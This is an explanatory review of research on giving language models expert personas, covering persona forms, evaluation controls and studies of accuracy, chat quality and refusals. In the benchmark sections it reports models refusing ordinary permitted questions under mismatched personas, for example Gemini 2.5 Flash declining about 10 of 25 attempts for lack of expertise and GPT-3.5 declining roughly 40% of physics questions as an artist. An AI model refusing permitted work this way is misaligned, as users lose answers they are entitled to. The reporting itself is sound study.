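# Expert personas for language models: effects on quality, alignment and diversity

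## What assigning an expert role means

An expert persona, or expert role, is text in a prompt that tells a language model to act as a member of a profession or as a named expert, such as "You are an experienced cardiologist." People type such lines into chatbots, companies write them into products, and engineers who make several models work together often give each one a different profession. The simplest personas take almost no effort to write, and the idea behind them is reasonable, since a lawyer and an accountant notice different things in the same contract. Only experiments can show whether a few words in a prompt produce anything similar in a language model, and the results depend a good deal on which effect one measures.

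### Models, prompts and agents

A language model is a program that continues text. Based on the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), selects one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers train it in two main stages. During pretraining, the model learns from very large amounts of text, including most of the facts it has about subjects such as bridges or heart valves. During instruction tuning, it learns to follow requests.

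A prompt is the text that a user submits to the model. Developers can also write a system prompt, which comes before the user's message and sets how the model should behave. According to OpenAI's guide *Prompt engineering*, these instructions cover matters like tone and goals and take priority over the user's prompt. An expert persona can go in either prompt. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as web search, and it may work alone or with other agents.

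A persona leaves the model's internal parameters as they were. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, set this out formally. Call the prompt c. For an answer of three tokens,

P(t₁, t₂, t₃ | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × P(t₃ | c, t₁, t₂)

and the persona is simply a part of c. Adding "you are a bridge engineer" makes some continuations likelier and others less likely. It might therefore bring out a fact that the model has learned but would otherwise have left out. It brings no new facts with it, though, unless somebody writes them into the persona, and so the length and content of the text matter.

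### From one line to a whole file

Suppose a town council pastes in an inspection note about cracks in a concrete footbridge and asks whether the bridge can stay open over the winter. The shortest persona for this (all the bridge examples here are invented) is a label:

> You are an experienced bridge engineer.

Next comes a paragraph of description:

> You are a structural engineer who has inspected small bridges for twenty years. You know how concrete ages in a wet climate. You write for council staff without technical training, and you tell them when only a site visit can settle a question.

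In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) used both forms. They wrote three versions of each of their twelve personas, at about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest version of the mathematician persona is "You are a mathematician." The longest describes a mathematician who has expertise in about eight branches of the subject, double-checks every arithmetic operation and watches for sign errors.

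The reminder to watch for sign errors is an ordinary instruction that would make sense without the mathematician. In *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering*, Loweimi, Daneshvar and colleagues (2026) recommend combining a role with instructions of this kind. They object to "Act as an expert CFO" (a chief financial officer) because it doesn't say what a CFO should look for, and they prefer a prompt that names the officer's responsibilities, such as cash discipline and downside risk. They add that the role changes what the answer emphasises but does not turn the model into a CFO. This is sensible advice, but it makes the effect of the role hard to isolate. If the second prompt gets a better review of a business plan, the improvement may come entirely from the list of things to check.

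A profile is longer again, at several pages, and describes a profession's methods, tools and standards. Kassis (2026), in *Scientific Agents*, evaluated a public collection of 503 such profiles with a median length of 2,549 words. They follow a ten-section template that covers, among other things, typical workflows, troubleshooting and reporting standards. The project's guidelines tell writers to remove or rewrite any sentence that would stay equally true with another profession's name in it. The bioinformatician's profile, for example, wants the organism and the version of the reference genome on record before an analysis counts as complete. A page from the bridge engineer's profile might contain this:

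> Before giving an opinion, state the material, the span, the date of the last inspection and the heaviest expected load. Compare each crack with the previous photographs. Treat a crack that has grown as active until measurements show otherwise. Report widths in millimetres.

The last form is a file about one person. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, presents a tool that takes a name, searches that person's essays, talks and interviews, groups the ideas that recur, and checks longer quotations against the saved source text. *COLLEAGUE.SKILL* (2026) describes a similar system that can also start from a colleague's work documents and review comments. It writes one file about the person's work and another about their persona. For the footbridge, the file might describe an imaginary inspector:

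> Aldane checks drainage before load. She closed the Mill Lane footbridge because of rust stains that two earlier inspectors had passed. She distrusts any report without dated photographs.

### What a role is supposed to supply

People who recommend expert roles tend to credit them with several benefits at once. These are worth separating because confirming each one takes different evidence. For files about named experts, Kassis distinguishes access to knowledge, a recognisable persona and the transfer of judgement. A fourth benefit, variety, matters mostly to people who run many roles side by side.

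Knowledge is the easiest of these to test. If a one-line role supplies it, the model should correctly answer questions with the role that it gets wrong without it. A profile or a personal file carries information of its own, so it should also do better than giving the model the same source material in a plainer form. Kassis ran this comparison with 20 obscure questions about four experts' documented positions. The agent answered all 20 correctly with the file loaded, but never more than 10 from memory, whatever persona it had. The perfect score means little, because the questions came from the same collection of texts as the file. An ordinary keyword search over that collection, which is a more informative comparison, got 15 to 17 right, and with 20 questions the remaining gap could be chance.

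A professional manner covers an answer's vocabulary, tone, format and order of topics. The test is whether readers who don't know which role produced an answer can identify the role more often than chance. In Kassis's version, four language models chose among four shuffled names, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. On short requests for advice, they identified the expert behind the sourced file in 63% to 92% of cases, depending on the model choosing. When the same requests came with several pages of task material, the range fell to between 50% and 63%. The manner is therefore recognizable, but other material in the prompt can weaken it. It also doesn't show that an answer is correct, since an answer can sound like a bridge engineer and still give the council bad advice.

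Most people who ask a model to act as a surgeon or an engineer presumably hope for expert judgement, the ability to choose well among things one already knows. An engineer with judgement can tell which crack matters, when the standard procedure does not fit, and when there is enough evidence to close the bridge. To show that a role supplies this judgement, a study needs cases where a competent expert would disagree with the model's default answer, and must then find that the role moves the model towards the expert's choice. Such cases are hard to construct. Kassis tried engineering tasks with planted problems and 16 new decision scenarios, but the agent without a persona already found 95% to 97% of the problems and gave the expected recommendation almost every time, so a persona could improve the results very little. Kassis proposes that the next test use decisions where the expert's documented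 view differs from the model's default, with raters who know the expert's work.

Variety is the number of distinct ideas, themes or answers in a set of outputs. An engineer, an insurance lawyer and a head of winter maintenance might each raise a point about the footbridge that the others miss. Hu and colleagues list earlier work that used personas to diversify artificial training data and to make the agents in a group behave less alike. A fair test compares, for example, ten answers from ten roles with ten answers from the same model without a role, because the model chooses tokens partly at random and its answers vary even without roles. Comparing the ten roles with a single plain answer would overstate the roles' effect on variety. Counting distinct ideas also doesn't measure whether the extra ones are good.

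### Two meanings of "alignment"

The word "alignment" has two largely unrelated meanings in this literature. *Auto-TA* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses agents with roles such as cardiac surgeon and psychologist to perform thematic analysis, a qualitative research method that labels passages of text with codes and groups the codes into themes. In that paper, alignment means how close the agents' themes are to those that human analysts had found in the same kind of material. A plainer name for this is reference match, which is how closely a model's output agrees with what human experts produced from the same material.

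Hu and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a model follows instructions about format and tone, satisfies users' preferences and refuses harmful requests. This sense, behavioural alignment, is closer to AI safety, and researchers can measure it without comparing the model's answer to a human expert's.

So a claim that personas "improve alignment" is incomplete unless it is clear which kind is meant. The footbridge report could follow the council's template exactly, in a tone everybody likes, but list quite different defects from the ones three human inspectors recorded. It would then have high behavioural alignment but a low reference match. Yi and colleagues caution that several sets of themes can be valid for one transcript, depending on who reads it. The reference-match score therefore partly depends on whose reading became the reference, and a low score does not prove that the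 model is wrong.

### Baselines, answer keys and judges

To find out what a persona adds, a researcher gives the same model the same task without one, as a no-role baseline. In practice, the baseline prompt sometimes still describes a role. Kassis's evaluation of the profiles used the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", while Salewski and colleagues used neutral personas such as "student" and "average person". Neutral personas are riskier because a model told to answer as an average person may well give an average person's answer, which makes the expert look good by comparison.

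Even a comparison with a clean baseline cannot show that expertise caused a difference. A 2,500-word profile changes the prompt in many ways besides naming a profession, and its length or methodical tone might be enough to alter the output. Researchers therefore add a mismatched role, a persona from a field unrelated to the task. For each matched profile, Kassis chose the profile from another field that was closest in length. In the footbridge case, this would be a pastry chef's profile of about the same length. If the pastry chef's profile helps as much as the engineer's, the improvement did not come from engineering expertise.

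Researchers then have to score the answers. In an answer-key test, the correct answers are fixed in advance. Kassis scored answers by checking for the right letter, the right sequence of steps or a number within 1% of the correct value, so no human or model had to judge quality. The results are hard to dispute, but such tests only work for questions with short, checkable answers. A test could include "What load can a beam of this span carry?" but not "Should we keep the bridge open?", at least not without losing most of what makes the second a question for an expert.

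To evaluate open-ended answers, many researchers use an LLM judge, a large language model that scores or ranks other models' answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), a typical example, compares a no-role baseline with three ways of adding expert roles. An LLM judge that does not know which prompt produced which answer rates each one on six qualities, including accuracy, depth of expertise and clarity. This method is cheap and quick, and it can grade questions that answer keys can't cover, but the result can depend on which model is the judge. Kassis had four models decide which of two answers sounded more like the expert, using the same 112 pairs. Two of them preferred answers based on a model's stereotype of the person to answers based on the sourced file, and the other two found no difference. The same models agreed much more when they checked answers against a written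 key.

### The first studies, in 2023

Three papers from 2023 did much to establish the idea that expert roles improve answers. All three used models that are now several generations old.

Salewski and colleagues gave the open model Vicuna-13B multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and added the words "If you were a", followed by a persona. In each of four broad subject areas, the expert in the exact subject scored highest, and experts from the same area beat those from other areas. There were exceptions. On high-school macroeconomics, which involves a lot of calculation, the matching expert did little better than chance. In another experiment, the personas wrote descriptions of birds and cars, which a separate image-recognition model then used to classify photographs. With ChatGPT as the writer, the persona from the right field led to roughly twice the accuracy of the persona from the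 wrong field. Both results show that the choice of role makes a difference, but they are weaker evidence that an expert role beats having no role, because much of the comparison is between personas.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *ExpertPrompting*, automated persona writing by showing GPT-3.5 three example requests, each paired with a description of the ideal expert to answer it, and having it write a description for each new request. For "Describe the structure of an atom", it wrote a paragraph about a physicist with a deep understanding of subatomic particles and the forces between them. The same model then answered the request with that paragraph in the prompt. On a sample of 500 requests, GPT-4 as LLM judge preferred the expert answers 48.5% of the time and the plain ones 23% of the time. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108, although the prompts included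 no request for length. Xu and colleagues took this as a possible sign of thoroughness, but it is also a confound, since they did not check whether the judge would have preferred the expert answers at equal length.

In *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023), Kong, Zhao and colleagues told ChatGPT that it was an excellent maths teacher and the user was one of its students, let it reply to accept the role, and then posed the problem. Accuracy on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, rose from 53.5% to 63.8%. On a task that involves joining the last letters of several words, it rose from 23.8% to 84.2%. The method beat the no-role baseline on 10 of 12 problem sets and roughly tied on the other two, where the model already scored above 97%.

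Expertise is a poor explanation for much of this. When Kong and colleagues swapped the maths teacher for a police officer or a farmer, AQuA accuracy was still 59.8%, well above the baseline. On a task about tracking coin flips, giving the model the role of the coin raised accuracy from 55.2% to 89.4%. Kong and colleagues suggest that role-play triggers step-by-step reasoning, which the models of the time often skipped on some tasks unless something in the prompt prompted it. The instruction "Let's think step by step" did even better on the coin flips, at 98.8%, though it did worse than role-play on 9 of the 12 sets. The choice of role still mattered, since a "math rookie" scored only 45.3% on AQuA. But if role-play does work by triggering reasoning, newer models that reason step by step by default have less to gain from it.

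By the following year, the practice had spread to model documentation, which recommended expert roles as a way to get more accurate answers, according to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once listed "enhanced accuracy" among the benefits and wrote of turning Claude into a "virtual domain expert". Its current guide, *Prompting best practices*, says a role focuses "behavior and tone". Later tests gave mixed results. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) reports gains on reasoning tasks, while *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (Romanov and Niederer, 2025) lists Kong and colleagues' result alongside two tests in which expert personas made no significant difference on factual questions.

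## Tests with an answer key

Researchers have compared accuracy with and without an expert role across many models and tests. With short roles, the difference is usually too small to distinguish from zero. Some models gain on some tasks, but good controls are needed to tell whether expertise contributes to the gain.

### One-line roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They collected 162 roles, of which 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships such as "mother" or "friend". They tested models from four open families (FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. Each model answered every question without a role, with lines like "You are a lawyer", and with lines like "You are talking to a lawyer".

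No role raised accuracy above the no-role baseline by a statistically significant amount. Most roles made no detectable difference, and some lowered accuracy. Roles from the question's own field beat roles from other fields by only about 0.4 percentage points, so a lawyer persona would get roughly one more law question right in 250 than a doctor persona would.

Zheng and colleagues also calculated how accurate the models would be if someone could pick the best role for each question after seeing the results. Accuracy rose significantly, but the gain is probably largely luck, since 162 slightly different prompts give a model many chances to hit the right one of four letters. They also tried to pick the best role in advance, but most of their methods barely beat a random choice, and with the largest Qwen model they did worse than random. One method used a classifier to identify the question's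 field (correctly 78% of the time) and then supplied the role that had done best in that field.

Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave seven models 162 personas and, as a control, 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant". In every model and dataset, the results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases. This suggests that roles affect a model's answers more than rewording alone does, though they don't reliably make the answers more accurate.

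In *Playing Pretend*, a Wharton School report, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with commercial models and harder questions. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level problems in biology, physics and chemistry on which people with a PhD in the field score about 65%. They also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model answered each question 25 times under each prompt.

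The expert prompts described the model as a "world-class expert" in a named field. For a physics question, the field could be physics, a neighbouring field such as mathematics, or an unrelated one such as economics. Basil and colleagues also tried three roles with little knowledge: a layperson, a young child who sometimes mixes things up, and a toddler who believes the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model, even when the expert matched the question's subject. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert role, and there were nine significant losses. The models evidently do respond to roles, since all three low-knowledge roles lowered o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond. This difference makes sense because a model can easily answer as if it knew less than it does, but not as if it knew more.

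There were two exceptions. The young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 2.9 to 16.4. Nobody has a good reason to expect this, and a study with dozens of comparisons will produce a few odd results. The other exception was on MMLU-Pro, where all five expert roles helped Gemini 2.0 Flash and the engineering expert added 8.9 points. Experts in different fields all helped with the same questions, so knowledge of a particular field is an unlikely cause. The five roles were also compared with the same baseline, so a baseline score that was low by chance would make all of them look good. Basil and colleagues think both exceptions are probably quirks of the two models.

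A mismatched expert persona could also stop a model from answering. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was assigned the role of an expert from outside the question's field, it refused to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the relevant expertise. This matters for products with a fixed role in the system prompt, because users ask about more than one subject.

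The default system prompt in the GPQA tests already called the model "a very intelligent assistant". An expert title might add less to that description than to an empty prompt, which may have made expert roles look slightly less useful than they are.

### Full profiles and their controls

A one-line role contains almost no information, so its failure is weak evidence that a full profile would also fail. Kassis tested full profiles, using those from *Scientific Agents* with the model Gemini 3.8 Flash. The questions came from nine tasks, including graduate-level science, medical examinations, climate science, and putting the steps of laboratory protocols in order. The model answered 4,488 questions under each of five system prompts, and each question's user message stayed the same across all five.

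Four comparisons help to separate the effect of field knowledge from the effects of a job title, general scientific advice and sheer length.

| Prompt compared with the matched profile | What it contains | What the comparison tests | Mean difference for the matched profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | "You are a helpful assistant." | Whether the profile is worth loading at all | −0.6 points |
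| One-line role | The opening sentence of the same profile | What the other pages add to the role | −0.5 points |
| Generic guide | Advice on scientific rigour under the same ten headings, with no field named | What field-specific content adds to general advice | −0.9 points |
| Mismatched profile | A full profile from another field, of nearly equal length | Whether the profession has to fit the question | −0.3 points |

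On average, the matched profile did slightly worse than every alternative. The 95% interval for its difference from the baseline runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points, so a small loss or no effect is plausible, but an average gain of any practical size is unlikely. The profile scored higher than the baseline on only two of the nine tasks, and neither gain was statistically significant. The largest loss, 2.2 points on medical questions, was no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

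Perhaps most strikingly, mismatched profiles did about as well as matched ones. The model received an ophthalmologist's profile for questions about hydraulics, and a flavour and fragrance chemist's profile for geometry and topology. Kassis warns against reading too much into any one control, since the prompts differ in several ways at once and some "unrelated" fields share concepts with the question. For instance, a haematology question came with the profile of a regenerative medicine scientist.

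With the profiles, the model wrote 1.5 to 2.3 times as many tokens, including its internal reasoning, and each successful answer cost 2.2 to 4.5 times as much. On a subset of questions that Kassis ran three times, median reasoning length rose from about 600 tokens to about 1,300, while accuracy barely changed. The generic guide and the mismatched profiles raised costs by similar amounts, but the one-line role kept them close to the baseline.

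Service errors during the experiment show how a test without these controls can mislead. On SuperGPQA, the set of graduate-level questions, 27.9% of requests with the short baseline prompt failed at the first attempt because of errors at the company that served the model, compared with 1.2% of requests with the profile. If Kassis had counted every failure as a wrong answer, the profile would have beaten the baseline by 71.6% to 54.0%. But the generic guide would have scored 72.2% and the mismatched profiles 71.9%, so the profession in the profile did not cause the difference. The service handled long prompts more reliably, for reasons that Kassis could not establish. The main results avoid the problem because Kassis repeated the failed requests.

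Multiple-choice questions may be a poor test of a profile that describes how to work, so Kassis also gave agents 60 bioinformatics problems, each with anonymised data files and the software to analyse them. The agents attempted every problem three times with the bioinformatician's profile and three times with the baseline prompt. They solved 46.7% with the profile and 56.7% without it, a difference of −10.0 points with an interval from −16.7 to −3.3. The profile did worse in two of the three rounds and tied in the other.

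Much of this gap comes from the limits on each attempt. An agent had 35 minutes and 600,000 tokens, and an attempt that reached either limit before answering scored zero. The agent resends its whole profile to the model at every turn. These agents took about 20 turns, so a profile of median length, about 4,800 tokens, would use nearly 100,000 tokens, or a sixth of the allowance. Agents with the profile hit a limit in 88 of 180 attempts, compared with 61 of 180 for the baseline, and solved 18 fewer problems.

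First-round attempts that finished within the limits did about equally well with the profile (87.9%) and without it (87.8%). This suggests that the profile used up budget without much changing the quality of the analysis. The comparison can't prove this, because the prompt affects which attempts finish, and the hardest problems probably drop out first. With a larger budget, the overall gap might shrink or vanish. But people who run agents have budgets, and a profile that uses a sixth of one needs to bring some benefit.

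Kassis tested only one model, and some agents may sometimes have had access to software that an earlier agent installed. Kassis works for K-Dense, which created the profiles. Any bias from that affiliation would probably favour the profiles, which makes the negative result somewhat easier to believe. The result doesn't count against shorter, task-specific instructions. Most of a profession-wide profile is irrelevant to any one question, and Kassis suggests that future tests load only the sections that apply.

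### Results in favour of expert roles

Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Principled Personas*. They tested nine open models on 27 tasks, totalling 21,575 questions on factual knowledge, mathematics and logic. Before testing, they set out how a persona ought to affect a model's accuracy and arrived at three measures.

*Expertise advantage* is the plain difference between having an expert role and having none. If M(p, T) is the accuracy on task T with persona p, and M(∅, T) the accuracy without a persona, then

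Adv(p, T) = M(p, T) − M(∅, T)

A model given the persona of an expert in the right field should score at least as well as it does with no persona. Luz de Araujo and colleagues don't require a gain, because a good model should already do its best without the persona.

*Robustness* concerns details that have no bearing on the task. The experiment used twelve names ("Your name is Gustavo") and six favourite colours. The measure is the lowest advantage that any persona in the group produces:

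Rob(T) = the minimum of Adv(p, T) over all irrelevant personas p

It should be zero, since a liking for green has no connection with algebra.

*Fidelity* asks whether accuracy follows the order that the personas imply, for example whether a persona with a college education beats one with only primary school. It compares every pair of personas and counts the pairs in the expected order (C) and in the reverse order (D):

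τ = (C − D) / (C + D), if there are no ties

Fidelity is 1 when every pair of expertise levels is in the expected order and −1 when every pair is reversed. Three levels make three pairs, so if two are in the expected order and one is reversed, fidelity is 1/3.

On expertise advantage, the models succeeded in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. These rates overstate the benefit, because a task with no significant difference counts as a success. Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on every task with personas written for each question, but no kind of persona significantly improved its accuracy on more than 37% of tasks. With very specialised experts, Gemma-2-27B got significantly worse on 22% of tasks and significantly better on 11%. No model improved significantly on physics or engineering, and none got significantly worse on history.

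The clearest average gains came from personas that a language model had written for each question. For a question about Chinese trade restrictions, the model might write "an expert in history", then "an expert in Chinese history", then "an expert in Chinese foreign trade history". The two narrower personas raised accuracy significantly across models and tasks, but the broad one and fixed labels such as "expert in biology" did not.

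A narrow persona can also contain a hint about how to do the task. Luz de Araujo and colleagues gave the persona-writing model some examples to imitate. In one, the persona for a problem about remainders is "an expert in modular arithmetic", which names the method for solving it. Another comes from a task where a passage contradicts real-world facts and the correct answer follows the passage. The narrowest expert there is good at applying information from a text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge", which restates the task's instruction. Unsurprisingly, this task was among those where expert personas helped or at least did no harm in every model. The experiment did not include a control prompt with the hint but no expert, which would show what the role itself contributes.

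The models were not robust to irrelevant persona details. Names or colours had a significant effect on 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of detail, and in the worst cases accuracy fell by almost 30 points. The measure exaggerates the problem somewhat because it uses the lowest of twelve noisy scores, which will usually fall below the baseline even if names have no effect. But irrelevant personas also lowered accuracy on average, which picking the worst case can't explain. Larger models were no more robust by default. Adding an instruction to ignore irrelevant attributes helped only the models with at least 70 billion parameters and tended to make smaller ones worse. A name and a few hobbies added to make an expert persona more lifelike may therefore reduce accuracy, so their effect is worth checking.

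The fidelity results agree fairly well with those of Zheng and colleagues. Accuracy was 0.8 points higher for each step up in specialisation, 0.7 for each step up in education, and only 0.2 for each step closer to the question's field. In most tasks, expert personas from the right field, a related field and an unrelated field performed about equally well.

*Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (Kang, Yu and Kim, 2025) also reports small gains when the persona's profession matches the subject. It used college-level MMLU questions in biology, chemistry and physics. With GPT-3.5, a biologist persona raised the biology score from 73.6% to 74.3%, and a chemist persona raised the chemistry score from 47.7% to 49.9%. Llama-3-8B gained 3.1 points with the biologist and 2.0 with the chemist, although the paper's appendix lists a lower chemist score, which would make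 that gain only 0.3 points. The physicist persona, however, lowered GPT-3.5's physics score from 54.3% to 50.5%.

This evidence is weak. The chemistry set has 100 questions, so GPT-3.5's gain there amounts to about two questions, and a physicist persona scored higher on chemistry than the chemist persona. The gains also disappeared in a newer model, GPT-4o mini, where the matching profession scored between 0.1 and 1.4 points below the no-role baseline in all three subjects.

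Kang and colleagues included an artist as a mismatched role, and their results show that such a control can't replace a baseline with no role. On the physics questions, the artist persona cut GPT-3.5's accuracy to 28.2%, partly because the model declined to answer about 40% of the time. One version of the instructions encouraged this by telling the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities" of the persona. A scientist persona scored 52.2%, which was 2 points worse than no role, but it would seem to add 24 points if compared only with the artist.

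*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, which covers 20 models and seven benchmarks, reports by far the largest gains, up to 44 points. In arithmetic, Gemma 3 12B improved most, scoring 23.2% on a set of algebra problems with the usual request to think step by step and 67.3% with an expert role. The problems have five options, so the baseline is close to chance, while other models of similar size scored between 59% and 70% without a role. A capable model that scores near chance may well be answering in a form that the grading script misreads. The script looks for the first text that fits the required answer format, so a role that changes the format of the answer could raise the score without improving the mathematics.

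GPT-4o's gain in that paper is harder to explain. Its score rose from 72.4% to 80.3% on the same problems, though the role it was given had scored best in trials with the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark. A role lowered Phi-4's score from 73.2% to 40.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of common-sense science questions.

Such reversals are common. According to *The Persona Paradox* (2026), medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20% on critical-care tasks and lowered it by similar amounts in primary care. Hu and colleagues found that every version of their expert personas reduced MMLU accuracy. On the same test, *Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reported small, mixed effects, with stronger models gaining more. Someone who wants a role to improve a product's accuracy therefore needs to test it with the model and task the product uses, preferably on questions that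 weren't used to choose the role.

### Small effects and open-ended work

"No significant gain" is a weaker finding than "no gain". The two exceptions that Basil and colleagues report have intervals between 11 and 14 points wide. If their other comparisons were about as uncertain, they could easily have missed a real improvement of three points. Asking each question 25 times reduces the uncertainty from randomness in the model's answers, but not the uncertainty from having only 198 questions.

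The same prompt produces different scores from one day to the next. When Kassis put the same 280 questions to the baseline three times, it scored 70.4%, 72.1% and 72.5%, and the verdict changed between runs on about 11% of the questions. A persona that seems to add two points in a single run of this size may have added nothing. The full set of 4,488 questions allows a much firmer conclusion about the average, but conclusions about individual subjects are less certain. On the 385 science questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult test, the data are consistent with anything from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.7.

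High scores can also hide an effect. Kassis's model answered more than 90% of the chemistry questions correctly under every prompt. Starting from 93%, a persona that corrected one mistake in ten would add only 0.7 points, too little for the test to distinguish from noise. But high scores can't be the general reason for the missing gains. Without a profile, the model got 42% on *Humanity's Last Exam* and 71% on SuperGPQA, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the profile brought no clear benefit on either.

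The more serious limitation is that an answer key can score only some kinds of work. Kassis points out that automatic grading can't assess the design of an experiment, the thoroughness of a review or the clarity of an explanation, and these are closer to what people want from an expert.

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) makes this argument after reviewing several of the accuracy studies. It compares answers to the same task with and without a persona on four qualities other than accuracy. These are how deep the expert content is, whether the answer completes procedures, whether it includes unsupported real-world details, and how strictly it follows instructions. A persona could improve some of these and worsen others. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* separates requests for advice from requests for an explanation, and notes that a role may add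 depth while making an answer less clear. Scoring only the final choice on a multiple-choice test would not measure either change.

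## Experiments across tasks and settings

A role can raise a model's scores on one kind of task and lower them on another, so an average over both may show almost no effect. Two studies from early 2026 looked for this pattern. Hu and colleagues tested one set of personas on factual questions, chat tasks and harmful requests, and *The Persona Paradox* compared the effect of hospital roles on emergency and routine medical cases.

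### Factual questions and chat tasks

Hu and colleagues tested six open models with twelve personas. Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral had ordinary instruction tuning. Mixtral is a larger model that uses only part of its network for each token. The other two models were reasoning-distilled, meaning that DeepSeek had trained a small model on the written-out reasoning of a much larger one. Eight of the personas were experts for particular chat tasks, such as a software engineer for coding. The other four described a way of behaving: a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant.

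Hu and colleagues tested factual knowledge on all 14,042 questions of MMLU. They counted the letter (A, B, C or D) to which the model gave the highest probability as its answer, rather than having it write one out. For chat they used MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part requests in eight categories, and had another model, Qwen3-32B, score each answer from 1 to 10.

MMLU accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest. Even the smaller drop means about 500 more wrong answers, far too many to be due to chance. On MT-Bench, long personas raised scores for writing, roleplay, reasoning, science and engineering (STEM), and extraction (pulling specified information out of a text). Extraction scores rose most, by 0.65 points. Coding scores fell by 0.65 points, and maths and humanities scores fell slightly.

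Two of the paper's examples show what affected the judge's scores. In one, Qwen drafted an email asking a supervisor for comments on a financial report. Without a role, it wrote a short, adequate request and scored 7 out of 10. Given the role of a professional writer, it added a subject line and a numbered list of points to comment on, and scored 9. In the other, Mistral calculated the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice. It answered correctly without a role (35 chances in 36), but in the role of a mathematician it miscounted the outcomes, and its score dropped from 9 to 1.5.

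These headline figures equal or come close to the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The table compares all three models with ordinary tuning, first without a persona and then with the expert that Hu and colleagues matched to the task.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 71.7 → 69.0 | 68.4 → 46.3 | 59.8 → 58.4 |
| Maths (1–10) | 8.50 → 8.35 | 7.22 → 7.05 | 9.05 → 6.10 |
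| Coding (1–10) | 7.40 → 6.75 | 8.30 → 7.15 | 9.00 → 7.35 |
| Writing (1–10) | 7.20 → 7.30 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 8.05 → 7.45 |
| Extraction (1–10) | 6.15 → 6.35 | 5.55 → 7.20 | 8.98 → 6.25 |
| STEM (1–10) | 7.95 → 8.55 | 8.28 → 8.75 | 9.05 → 8.10 |
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 60.3 → 67.3 | 52.9 → 62.0 | 85.5 → 87.4 |

The losses on MMLU, maths and coding and the rise in refusals appear in every model. The gains in chat quality are much less consistent. Writing improved only in Qwen, by 0.10, and Mistral got worse in all eight chat categories. Qwen's extraction gain is 0.20 here, compared with 0.65 in the headline result. Each category has only ten requests, and the paper reports a margin of several tenths of a point for most of these scores, so many of the smaller differences could be noise.

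Llama's drop on MMLU probably has little to do with lost knowledge. In the social sciences, its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model that favoured one letter whatever the question would also score about 25%, so the persona may have disrupted the answer format that this scoring relies on. Hu and colleagues used a helpful assistant instead of an expert persona for both the social sciences and a group of miscellaneous subjects, where it lowered Llama's accuracy by only 6.2 points. Emptying Llama's default system prompt without adding a persona also lowered its MMLU score, from 68.4% to 64.0%, so some of the apparent damage from personas may come from removing that prompt.

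### An explanation from the stages of training

Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the two stages of training. They argue that a model can use the facts, maths and code from pretraining without much help from instruction tuning, which supplies tone, format and refusals. A persona is another instruction, so in their view it strengthens the habits from instruction tuning and interferes with recall. Longer personas should increase both effects, and in the main results the longest persona did cause the largest loss on MMLU and the largest rise in refusals.

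The same account implies that a model with more training in obeying system prompts should react more strongly to a persona. Hu and colleagues rank Llama highest on such training and Mistral, which has no default system prompt, lowest. The changes in MMLU accuracy and in refusals follow this order, but the comparison covers only three models, including Llama, whose MMLU result is odd. Moving the persona from the system prompt to the user's message also made a difference for Llama but very little for Qwen or Mixtral.

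With the reasoning-distilled models, by contrast, every persona tended to help on reasoning, coding and STEM requests, whatever its field. The Qwen-based model scored 5.10 on coding without a persona, 6.55 as a software engineer and 6.33 on average across all twelve personas. Its training material consisted largely of reasoning, code and science, and Hu and colleagues suggest that any long piece of context triggers the reasoning it learned there. If so, the persona's profession is nearly irrelevant, which fits the 2023 result in which a police officer persona improved algebra scores almost as much as a maths teacher persona. On MMLU, though, the matched personas cut the Qwen-based model's accuracy from 52.6% to 34.4%.

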